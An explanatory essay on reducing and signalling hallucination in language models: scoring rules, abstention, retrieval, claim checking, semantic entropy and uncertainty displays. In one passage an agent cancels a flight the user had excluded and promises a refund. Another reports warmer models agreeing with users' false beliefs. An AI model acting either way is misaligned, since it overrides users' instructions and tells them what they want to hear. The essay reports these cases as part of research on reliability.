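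The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, it scores −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5.

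Kalai and colleagues also examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards and found that only WildBench, which grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. But under WildBench's instructions, a fair answer with some hallucinations should get 5 or 6, while a reply that doesn't help solve the problem should get 3 or 4. "I don't know" would probably get the lower score. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, reports a separate calibration error, but a model could get a perfect calibration score by answering every question wrongly and stating 0% confidence each time.

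Kalai and colleagues argue that developers select data, designs and training methods by their scores, so a scoring rule that favors guessing will end up favoring models that guess. It would be surprising if scores had no such influence, but they did not test this by comparing models trained under different scoring rules.

### The test on four frontier models

Kalai and colleagues did test whether scoring by accuracy would discourage developers from using a remedy that works. In February 2026 they ran SimpleQA on four leading models. In the remedy they tested, the model answers each question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the user gets the first answer, and if they don't, the user gets "I don't know". Disagreement is a warning sign, as with the three dates a chatbot gave for Kalai's birthday. Engineers have built more elaborate checks on the same principle.

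The table shows each model before and after the remedy. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the two scores that Kalai and colleagues report.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

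A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy for all four models, while one who used the penalized score would adopt it for all four. For Gemini 3 Pro, the remedy removed 19 wrong answers per hundred questions but also 10 right ones. That is a good trade if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. The trade is much better for GPT-5, where the remedy removed 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones.

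### Open rubrics

Human examiners have long deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that a language model can be given the marking rule with the question, an approach they call an open rubric. If the rule is hidden, the model must apply the same caution to every question, although a made-up acronym does much less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. If the question states the rule, the model can guess when guessing is acceptable and abstain when an error would be harmful.

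In the experiment, each question included a sentence offering 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% credit for abstaining, which corresponds to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. At a penalty of 1, this sentence alone raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Adding the two-answer remedy raised them to 0.30 and 0.26. With one exception, the models abstained more as the credit for abstaining increased.

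Open rubrics also removed the conflict with accuracy. When the question offered no credit for abstaining, the remedy raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.73 and slightly raised that of the other three models. Because abstaining was pointless under that rule, this version of the remedy had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. A sensible developer would do the same, so the comparison is fair to the proposal, but it doesn't show that a model can abstain more without losing right answers.

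When GPT-5-mini was told to make its best guess, it answered 21.8% of the questions correctly, up from 16.0%, and overtook o4-mini's 20.2%. Its low accuracy had come partly from declining to answer questions that it could sometimes get right.

The results are less encouraging at the higher penalties of 3 and 9, where all four frontier models scored below zero without the remedy. Each would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question. The models were given the threshold and still answered too often. An open rubric specifies how sure a model needs to be before it answers, but the model also has to estimate how sure it should be, and these four overestimated it.

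### Idealized facts, silent users and lost answers

Theorem 3 assumes that facts are arbitrary, and many aren't. A model can't work out a chemist's birthday from her career, but it can place her birth within a decade or so if it knows when she received her doctorate. The theorem also assumes error-free training text, one way of writing each fact, and training questions that resemble the ones users ask. Kalai and colleagues reply that real conditions are mostly worse, since false pages and varied wording should add errors. That seems right for these three assumptions, but not for the assumption that facts are arbitrary, because patterns among facts reduce errors. Theorem 1 still applies to facts that a model can partly infer, but someone then has to measure how well the model judges them.

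OpenAI argues that hallucination is not inevitable, as some readers have taken the mathematics to mean, because a model can always abstain. It adds that abstaining well doesn't require a large model. For example, a small model with no ability in Māori can abstain whenever it gets a question in Māori, while a model with limited ability has to estimate whether it can answer correctly.

A harder problem for open rubrics is that users rarely state a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues concede, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use. A patient asking about a dose, for example, will not specify how confident the model should be before it answers. The company that runs a medical chatbot could put a threshold in the model's standing instructions, which would cover some of the cases that matter most. For general chatbots, Kalai and colleagues suggest tests that hide the scoring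 rule but score each error by its seriousness, so that a model has to recognize high stakes without being told. They admit that it would be difficult to agree on how serious different harms are.

Telling a model not to guess doesn't reliably work either. In the birthday example from the OpenAI preprint, the model gave three wrong dates even though the prompt told it to answer only "if you know".

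Abstaining also discards some right answers, so more of it is not always an improvement. A reader who can easily check a date may prefer "probably 1921" to nothing, but a scheme that sorts replies into right, wrong and abstained has no category for that answer. Kalai and colleagues, who use such a scheme, call it deliberately simple and want tests to cover hedged answers too. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on questions it must answer from memory, and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was only slightly lower, so the extra answers were wrong about as often as they were right. Their value depends on what the user would do with them.

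### How current models score

The most widely quoted test of both knowledge and abstention comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1.

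It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. This is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that gets 90 questions right and 10 wrong, and never abstains, has a hallucination rate of 100%.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly. It must therefore get about 12% wrong and decline or only partly answer the other 9%. When it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time.

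Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. This is a share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, although Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, calls it a rate "on factual questions", which sounds like a share of all questions. Voss also notes that the model is among those with at least 45% of answers right, so it gets at most about 2.3% of all questions wrong. In exchange, it leaves at least about a third of the questions without a full answer. A model with a 4% hallucination rate would otherwise score above 64, and only Fable 5.2 does that at any setting.

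Which of the two models scores higher depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 1, Fable 5.2 does, because it gives more correct answers. At a penalty of 9, its 12 wrong answers per hundred questions would bring its score down to about −29, while Gemini 4 Carbon would score at least 24. Fable 5.2 might abstain more if it were told about the heavier penalty, and an open rubric would show whether it does.

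OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, an earlier release than GPT-6.2 Astra, was tested in September on the old questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) put its hallucination rate at 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy was four points higher. A model that also learns more can therefore guess much less without giving fewer right answers. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, answered more often when uncertain. Its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports, but its net score was seven points higher than Opus 4.8's.

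A model can have a very low hallucination rate and still be a poor source of knowledge. Artificial Analysis found that MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on the old questions, at 1%. This fits OpenAI's point that a small model that knows no Māori can simply say "I don't know" when asked a question in Māori.

### Whether leaderboards now penalize errors

OpenAI argued in 2025 that a separate hallucination test has little effect while hundreds of accuracy tests reward guessing, and that the main tests had to change. Artificial Analysis has moved some way in that direction with its Intelligence Index, a combined score that developers and journalists often quote. Version 4.0 dropped three older tests and added AA-Omniscience and others, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes. By June 2026, accuracy on AA-Omniscience made up 8% of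 the index and avoiding hallucination 4%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists these weights as 10% and 5% in version 5.0.1.

That is enough to affect a ranking. Fewer hallucinations helped Google's Gemini 4 Argon draw level with GPT-6 Astra on the index in September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). But much of the index still rewards guessing in the way Kalai and colleagues criticize. HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, counts for 10% and gives no credit for "I don't know". Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks on a computer's command line, counts for another 10% and records only a pass or a fail.

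Artificial Analysis also runs a legal test, outside the index, that is stricter about fabrication. A document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This discourages a model from adding an invented case to otherwise good work. The test gives less reason to admit ignorance, because a document that omits something the grader requires also fails.

The details of a penalty matter, because the index's own formula can lower a model's score for a correct answer. Take a model with Fable 5.2's results on 100 questions: 79 right, 12 wrong and 9 declined. Its hallucination rate is 12 out of 21, or 57%, and the two components together give it 10 × 0.79 + 5 × 0.43, or about 10.04 points. If it correctly answers one of the questions it had declined, its accuracy rises to 80%, but its hallucination rate also rises, to 12 out of 20, and its total falls to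 10.00. The plain net score would rise from 67 to 68.

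## The view that the surrounding system should supply and check the facts

An open rubric can lead a model to withhold a doubtful birthday, but the user still doesn't get the right one. Engineers who build retrieval and checking systems treat reliability as a property of the whole product, and argue that the model doesn't need to remember the date if another part of the product can look it up. Newspapers print mostly accurate stories even though reporters make mistakes, because editors and fact-checkers read the copy first. A language model's output could be checked in a similar way.

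The argument is strongest for the kind of fact that models get wrong most often. A register of births contains the kind of arbitrary fact behind Kalai and colleagues' lower bound. Once the system has fetched the right entry, the model only has to read the date, however often that date occurred in the training text. Retrieval also covers facts that are newer than the training text or were never published, such as an airline's internal fare rules. The airline can correct its policy page in a minute, and the next answer can use the correction without retraining.

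A checker can then catch some of the errors that remain. If a model gets 10% of its claims wrong and a checker catches 80% of the false ones, only 2% of all claims are false and undetected, even though neither the model nor the checker is very good by itself. But this requires the checker to catch 80% of the mistakes this particular model makes, and a checker trained on the same genealogy page as the model may well pass the same wrong date. Much of the doubt about this view concerns how independent the checks are.

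### How retrieval works

Patrick Lewis and colleagues coined the term "retrieval-augmented generation" in 2020. They split Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages and trained a model to answer questions using the passages a search returned. Current systems follow broadly the same steps.

The operator first builds an index. A small model called an encoder turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passages with related meanings get similar embeddings. The operator must also decide how finely to divide the documents. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, indexed the same 627 records from four European heart guidelines in two ways. The coarse index had 525 passages and kept each table whole, while the fine one had 1,035 and gave each recommendation its own passage, along with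 its strength and level of evidence. The embedding of a whole table blends many recommendations, so a question about one of them may match it poorly. But a row separated from its heading may no longer show which patients it covers.

When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into an embedding u, and the system compares this with the embedding v of each passage, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

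cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The system keeps the k passages with the highest cosines, and k was five in the cardiology study.

A passage with high similarity to the query is on the right subject but may not answer the question. For example, "customers may claim within 90 days" and "customers may not claim after travel" probably have similar embeddings. Many systems therefore add a second ranking step, which *HART* (Liang, 2026) uses to find evidence against false statements. A model called a cross-encoder reads the query and one candidate passage together and scores the pair. It can take account of a "not" that the embeddings blur, but it has to run separately for each pair. This would take too long for millions of passages, so it re-ranks only the few that the first search returned.

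The software then puts the best passages into the model's input with the question and an instruction to answer from them. Lewis and colleagues combined the passages mathematically. For a question x, an answer y and retrieved passages z, one version of their model computes

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z),

where p(z | x) is the weight that the search gives a passage. Suppose a search gives the airline's current policy page a weight of 0.8 and an old forum post 0.2. If the model would answer "no refund after travel" with probability 0.9 from the policy page and 0.3 from the post, the combined probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Most products now skip the sum and give the model all the passages at once.

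To produce citations, the software numbers the passages, the model writes a number after each sentence, and the software turns the number into a link. The model generates that number like any other token, so the link can lead to a passage that doesn't support the sentence, and researchers have found such links in deployed products. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, describes a design in which the system first selects exact spans from the sources, groups those that together support one sentence, and only then writes the sentence. This makes each sentence easier to trace to its sources, though a selected span can still omit a qualification that came just before it.

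### From one search to many

A single search works when the question names the thing to look for. Finding out who led the institute where a chemist took her doctorate takes two searches, one to identify the institute and another to find its leader. Self-Ask and ReAct, two methods from 2022, let a model write a follow-up question or call a search tool partway through its answer. Research agents now search many times, using what they read to decide what to look for next. Huang warns that an early mistake can misdirect the rest of the chain. If the agent picks the wrong institute, for example, every later search will help it build a coherent answer about the wrong person.

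Even one round of searching can help a great deal. In an early experiment that Huang reports, researchers gave GPT-4 search results for 500 questions, many of which concerned changing facts or contained false premises. Its accuracy rose by 31 percentage points when they marked only the main answer and by 47 when every detail had to be right, so searching evidently removed many false details as well as wrong answers. On the stricter measure, increasing the number of retrieved items from one to five added 9.2 points, while increasing it from ten to fifteen added only 2.0.

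Retrieval creates a new problem when a passage contradicts the answer the model would otherwise have given, because either one may be out of date. In one experiment in Huang's review, labels showing where each piece of information came from raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions, lowered it by 0.7 on another and raised it by 0.6 overall, so labelling by itself does little to help the model decide which source to believe.

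### Checking an answer claim by claim

Claim-level verification began as a way of grading models. FActScore, from 2023, split machine-written biographies into individual facts and checked each against Wikipedia. SAFE, from 2024, checked facts by searching the web. Other researchers used similar checks to correct answers. RARR searched for evidence on a finished draft and edited whatever the evidence contradicted. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions about its own draft, answers them separately and revises the draft to match. Huang notes that these answers still come from the same model's knowledge.

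Masimov and colleagues used a current version of the procedure. They had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about heart disease from memory, each in six or seven sentences, and told it to be specific and not to hedge. The system split each answer into claims and set aside those about the individual patient, which no guideline could confirm. For each remaining claim, it retrieved five passages, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged whether the passages refuted the claim. The system then rewrote refuted claims and checked the answer again.

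The researchers then verified the checker's results, which few evaluators do. Of the 606 claims it flagged on the first pass, only 284 were true hallucinations. The checker was wrong in 235 cases. Another 50 claims departed from the guideline because they followed a different source, and 37 matched another version of the guideline. Counting every flagged claim would therefore have reported about twice as many hallucinations as the checker had correctly identified. A single run also caught only 36% to 41% of the true hallucinations, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%.

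Masimov and colleagues report that the procedure cut hallucinated content roughly tenfold and left genuine errors in 1.7% of the final output. That is hard to reconcile with a checker that misses more than half of the errors in a single run, unless the figure excludes errors the checker never flagged. A doctor's blind review of 100 accepted claims gives some idea of how common these missed errors are, with an estimated 3.2% of accepted claims wrong (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%). The corrections also introduced 35% of the genuine errors found in the final answers.

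A system can rewrite a claim that fails a check, delete it, or replace it with source text. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) compared these three methods in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. One claim read "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but only the possible 15-year prison sentence appeared in the source. Deleting the claim removed this supported part too, while the other two methods kept it.

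They applied all three methods to 916 answers that a detector had flagged. The table gives the verdicts of one judge, Llama 3.1 70B.

| Repair | Claims kept | Answers still judged to contain unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete the claim | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replace it with source text | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite it | 79.3% | 70.5% |

Two other judge models ranked the methods in the same order but gave very different estimates of the effect. Deletion reduced the share of faulty answers by 39 points according to one and by 4 according to the other. All three judges also rejected far too many good answers. Llama accepted only 22% of those that human annotators had marked as clean. The ranking is therefore more believable than the percentages, though part of it is automatic, since an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. The "claims kept" measure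 also overstates how much content the milder repairs preserve. In one case the system replaced a sentence about a restaurant's ambiance with one about its menu, and this counted as preserved content.

Long research reports are harder to check than short answers because many of their sentences have no citation, and the papers they do cite may be outdated or disputed. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) describes a checker that splits a report into segments, extracts statements with names, dates or numbers, and searches repeatedly for evidence on each. The agent in *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) also reads the whole report for context, summarizes the documents it finds and queries each one for details the summary left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches again. On the researchers' own test of research reports, this agent was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than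 SAFE and 14.3 points more accurate than a general research agent they had adapted for checking. However, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that no current benchmark covers the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

### What an imperfect checker achieves

A checker could make an answer much more likely to be free of false claims. Suppose an answer has 20 independent claims, each with a 10% chance of being false. The chance that all 20 are true is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Now add a checker that removes 80% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. Each original claim then has a 2% chance of being false and remaining in the answer, so the chance that no false claim remains is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. On average, the checker also removes 0.9 of the 18 true claims.

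The 5% is optimistic. In Mulakkayala and colleagues' test, the checker flagged 86% of the unsupported claims but also 27% of the sound ones (1,549 of 5,715). The table applies those rates to the same imaginary answer.

| Checker | False claims removed | True claims removed | Chance that no false claim remains | True claims lost, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0 |
| Hypothetical | 80% | 5% | 67% | 0.9 |
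| With the measured rates | 86% | 27% | 75% | 4.9 |

At the measured rates, the answer is a little more likely to be free of error, but it loses more than a quarter of its correct content. Most systems let the operator adjust the threshold for flagging a claim. In the same test, a much lower threshold still caught 79% of the unsupported claims while flagging 19% of the sound ones. No setting came near the hypothetical 5%.

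The assumption that claims are independent matters even more. Errors often occur together, for instance when a model confuses two people with the same name and gets the whole biography wrong. In the extreme case, 10% of answers are false in every claim and the rest are entirely true, so 90% of answers are free of error without a checker. The hypothetical checker would have to remove all 20 claims to clear a false answer, which happens 1.2% of the time, so it raises the figure only to 90.1%. But it would remove about 16 of the 20 claims, and an operator could reject the whole answer when so many claims fail, which would catch nearly all of these cases.

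### Agreement among samples and semantic entropy

When there is no document to check against, a system can ask the model the same question several times and look for disagreement among the answers, as in the two-answer remedy that Kalai and colleagues tested. SelfCheckGPT (2023) compares each sentence of an answer with other answers to the same prompt.

Comparing the wording alone would produce many false alarms, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ as text but not in meaning. Semantic entropy corrects for this by grouping the answers by meaning first. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a second model can judge. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls into group i, the entropy is

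H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Suppose the system asks for the chemist's birthday ten times. Six answers mean 12 March 1921, three mean 4 May 1919 and one means 30 June 1924. The entropy is then

H = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.30 bits.

Ten answers that each give a different date would have an entropy of 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten answers. Ten differently worded versions of "Paris" would have an entropy of zero because they share a meaning, whereas an entropy computed from the exact wording would again be 3.32 bits. The operator chooses an entropy cutoff above which the system abstains or searches for evidence.

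Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford tested the method in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one in 79% of pairs, compared with 69% for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. Chance would give 50%, so the measure is useful but far from decisive.

The method detects instability in a model's answers. If the only date in the training text is the typing error on the genealogy page, the model may give that date ten times out of ten. The entropy is then zero, the same as for "Paris". More samples don't help, since they all come from the same weights. Huang makes the same point about sampling in general, that agreement between samples isn't independent evidence. The method can also flag correct answers, since a model asked to name a Nobel laureate in chemistry may give ten different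 names that are all correct.

This limits what the combined system can do without an outside document. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method targets arbitrary errors, not systematic ones.

### Finding the passage behind an answer

A system that answers from documents can also record which passages an answer is based on. It can ask the model to identify them, but the model's reply may be wrong. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) gave GPT-4o only the sentences it had named as its sources and asked the same question again. The model gave an equivalent answer in 65% to 79% of cases, depending on the set of documents.

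Their own tool, BLIP, turns this test into a requirement. It looks for a small set of sentences P within the full text T such that the same model, asked the same question, gives an equivalent answer from P alone. The set is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer. Trying every subset of a text's n sentences would take 2ⁿ calls to the model. Removing one sentence at a time is simpler, but on scientific papers it took more than two hours and cost over a hundred times as much as asking the original question.

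BLIP avoids most of that work by removing large pieces of text first. It divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by their relevance to the question and answer. Then it adds blocks from the top of the ranking until the model gives the original answer again. If that takes too many blocks, BLIP switches to halving the range of blocks it has to consider. In the second phase, it deletes one sentence, then two at a time, then four, for as long as the answer stays the same. When a deletion changes the answer, BLIP restores the deleted sentences and goes back to deleting one.

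The final passages made up between 3% and 12% of the text in five sets of documents and always reproduced the answer, as the method guarantees. In tests on tables, where Lin and colleagues knew which rows contained the answer, BLIP found exactly those rows for at least 96% of questions. Eight people used the passages to check answers and gave the passages an average rating of 4.75 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for passages from an ordinary similarity search. The study is tiny, but it addresses a real need among journalists working with the team, who have more than 3,500 police files to search for the names of officers who used force.

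A passage can reproduce an answer without showing that the answer is true. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking what year a paper appeared, where BLIP might return an entry from the paper's reference list that happens to have the same year. The guarantee that a passage reproduces the answer also means little for some calculations. For example, the single number 3 reproduces the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the model has misread the document, BLIP will return the misread passage, so a person can see the mistake without reading all 35 pages of a police file.

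### Tracing an error through an agent's steps

An agent's answer may rest on something it wrote several steps earlier. For example, a customer gives an airline assistant a user ID early in a conversation, and the assistant uses it to look up the booking, which shows insurance. The customer later mentions a health problem. The assistant then decides that the customer is eligible, cancels the booking and says, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". An ordinary attribution method, which looks once for the earlier text that most influenced this promise, picks the message confirming the cancellation, which contains nothing about insurance.

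Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, address this by repeating the search at every step. Their tool starts from the statement and scores all earlier turns, for example by the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next computation. It keeps up to three of the highest-scoring turns. If one is a message from the user, that branch of the search ends. If it is a result from a tool, such as the booking record, Tokengeist moves to the call that requested it. If the assistant wrote the turn, Tokengeist repeats the search from that turn. It then discards the weaker links.

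Tang and colleagues tested this on 3,970 statements from 685 conversations. A single search found 11% to 38% of the original sources, and the repeated search found 82% to 94%. They also traced false statements. In one conversation, the user asks an assistant to cancel a flight and a hotel, then adds "not the flight", but the assistant cancels the flight anyway. They traced the error to the first request, which the assistant had followed despite the correction. With attention weights as the signal, the score for locating such origins rose from 0.16 to 0.66, where 1 means finding every true origin and no false ones.

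Those figures need some caution because the benchmark contains only 108 false statements, and language models drew the "correct" trails, which people then checked in samples. Tokengeist also did poorly at finding the evidence that would have corrected an error, scoring 0.28 with the same signal. This is expected, since the words "not the flight" did not produce the cancellation. If the model invented a detail outright, there is no earlier turn to trace it to. The tool is useful to a developer investigating why an agent went wrong, but a customer still needs the insurance policy to check whether the refund exists.

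### Time and expense

Every one of these checks requires more searches or more calls to a model. Masimov and colleagues' entire project cost $51.82 for 1,920 runs, or less than three cents a run, so verifying a medical answer is cheap compared with a doctor's time. But three cents per question would be a large bill for a free chatbot that answers millions of trivial questions. BLIP adds between 1.1 and 1.4 times the cost of the original question, more than doubling the total, and takes roughly four to ten seconds. Semantic entropy with ten samples requires generating ten answers instead of one, then comparing them.

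Running checks in parallel reduces the wait but costs the same. If checking one claim takes three seconds, checking 20 takes a minute in sequence or about three seconds in parallel. *DeepFact*'s cheaper version checks related claims together so that they can share evidence.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (2026) criticizes systems that check every answer equally hard and proposes adjusting the effort according to confidence. This saves money, but errors that the model makes consistently are then checked less, because they look confident. It is safer to decide by the stakes. A system could check every drug dose and deadline against a document, even when the model answers consistently, and leave most film dates unchecked.

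### When to abstain or ask a person

If a search finds nothing that bears on a claim, the system has reason to search once more with a different query. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that does this, fetching more documents whenever its confidence in a check is low and flagging for the user whatever it still can't verify. When only part of an answer lacks support, withholding that part is better than refusing altogether. In Huang's example, a document gives the location of an event but not the date, and the system should return the location. If a question has an unsupported premise, the system should explain what is wrong with the premise.

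Operators can set the cutoff for withholding claims with conformal prediction. They take n questions with known answers and have the system score its confidence in each claim. For each question, they find the lowest cutoff at which all the surviving claims are right. To keep the chance of an error in an answer below α, they sort these cutoffs from lowest to highest and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 questions and an α of 10%, that is the 90th. The guarantee holds on average over questions like the ones used for calibration, not for any particular answer, and it no longer applies if users start asking other kinds of questions. A strict limit may also leave answers that are correct but nearly empty.

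A system should pass a question to a person when the expected harm of an error exceeds the cost of the person's time. If an answer has probability q of being right, an error costs H and a reliable human check costs c, this condition is (1 − q)H > c. Suppose a wrong answer about a fare costs an airline $500 and an employee's check costs $5. The chatbot should then answer alone only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. This is a demanding standard for a system whose confidence may be poorly calibrated, so for some questions it is simpler to require a person every time.

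The formula also assumes that the person is right. For *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists to check reports in their own fields and offered a bonus for accuracy. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden test claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which they reviewed the verdicts and evidence of increasingly capable checking agents. A system that refers a difficult claim to a person should therefore include its evidence.

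## The view that users need signs by which to judge answers

Specialists who checked claims for *DeepFact* did much better once they could see the checking agents' evidence. Interface designers want to give ordinary readers similar help. They argue that no filter will catch every false answer, so people will always have to decide which answers to accept, and the interface should give them something better to judge by than the answer's tone.

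Errors go undetected partly because a model's confidence shows how often it is wrong better than it shows which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 75% of the time and always reports 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone identify the 25% of answers that are wrong.

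Researchers usually measure discrimination by comparing pairs of right and wrong answers. Semantic entropy scored 79% on this test, and most published results for realistic factual questions fall between 70% and 85%. With a signal this weak, a model that cuts its error rate from 25% to 5% must discard more than half of its right answers. On 100 questions, 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones would become about 37 right and 2 wrong, with about 60 questions left unanswered. Newer models may discriminate better, but Gemini 4 Carbon still leaves many questions unanswered to keep its errors rare.

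A system that shows its uncertainty can keep more of those answers. It also lets the user, who knows what is at stake, decide how much uncertainty to accept. "Probably 1921" is good enough for someone curious about the chemist, but not for someone writing her obituary.

### Judging by style

Readers who can't see how reliable an answer is tend to judge it by how it is written. Dutch communication scientists found that users rated an eloquent system that gave false information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. The equal ratings suggest that users noticed accuracy to some extent, since they would presumably have rated the eloquent system higher otherwise, but that fluency made up for the lack of it.

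A conversational manner has a similar effect. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were testing a new AI health assistant, then had it give them false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) also found that a warm tone made people agree more often with a chatbot's wrong answers.

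Warmth may be a sign of lower accuracy. Researchers at Oxford found that models they trained to sound warmer had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as giving medical advice, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026). The warmer models were also about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief, and their accuracy fell most when the user expressed sadness or another emotion.

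A pleasant style doesn't always mislead people, though. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot made them less susceptible to its false answers. So designers can't assume that a plainer or ruder chatbot would make people more careful.

### What models know and what readers think they know

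Some of the information that readers lack is already in the model. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' internal confidence with readers' confidence in the models' answers. For multiple-choice questions, they measured internal confidence as the probability that the model gave to the letter it chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

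Steyvers and colleagues then showed 122 people the answers with the models' ordinary explanations, but without those probabilities, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. The overestimate may be larger than in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions with a wide spread of model confidence. As a result, the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and the participants had no way of knowing that.

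In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations in nine versions, combining three levels of expressed confidence with three lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates came closer to the truth and distinguished better between right and wrong answers. This is probably the best evidence for expressing a model's uncertainty in words. But such wording can only separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the model's internal confidence does, so a wrong answer given high confidence by the model will still sound confident.

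### How each design should work

A reader deciding whether to check an answer faces much the same choice as the airline deciding whether to involve an employee. Some designs are meant to help the reader better estimate how likely the answer is to be right, and others to make checking easier.

A general warning, such as the banner "AI can make mistakes", lowers users' trust in right and wrong answers alike. It may still prompt users who had forgotten that chatbots make errors to check the answers.

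A verbal hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but she may have been born in 1921," applies to a particular answer and is hard to miss because it is part of the sentence. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, cite earlier research in which people differed widely over what "very confident" means and responded very differently to small changes in how a model phrased its doubt.

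Percentages are more precise than verbal labels, and they let readers apply their own cutoff. A label such as "high confidence" is quicker to read, but the designer decides where "high" begins. Warren and colleagues drew both designs for a question about a medicine's side effects, along with one in which a check mark or warning symbol opened to show more detail. A number can still mislead readers who don't know what it measures. Some of the eight people they interviewed took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source.

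Highlighting gives a separate signal for each part of an answer. If a reply about a medicine is correct except for the dose, a highlight on the dose shows the reader what to check. Highlighting requires a score for each claim, like those from the claim-level checkers. In one experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also led people to reject correct answers more often.

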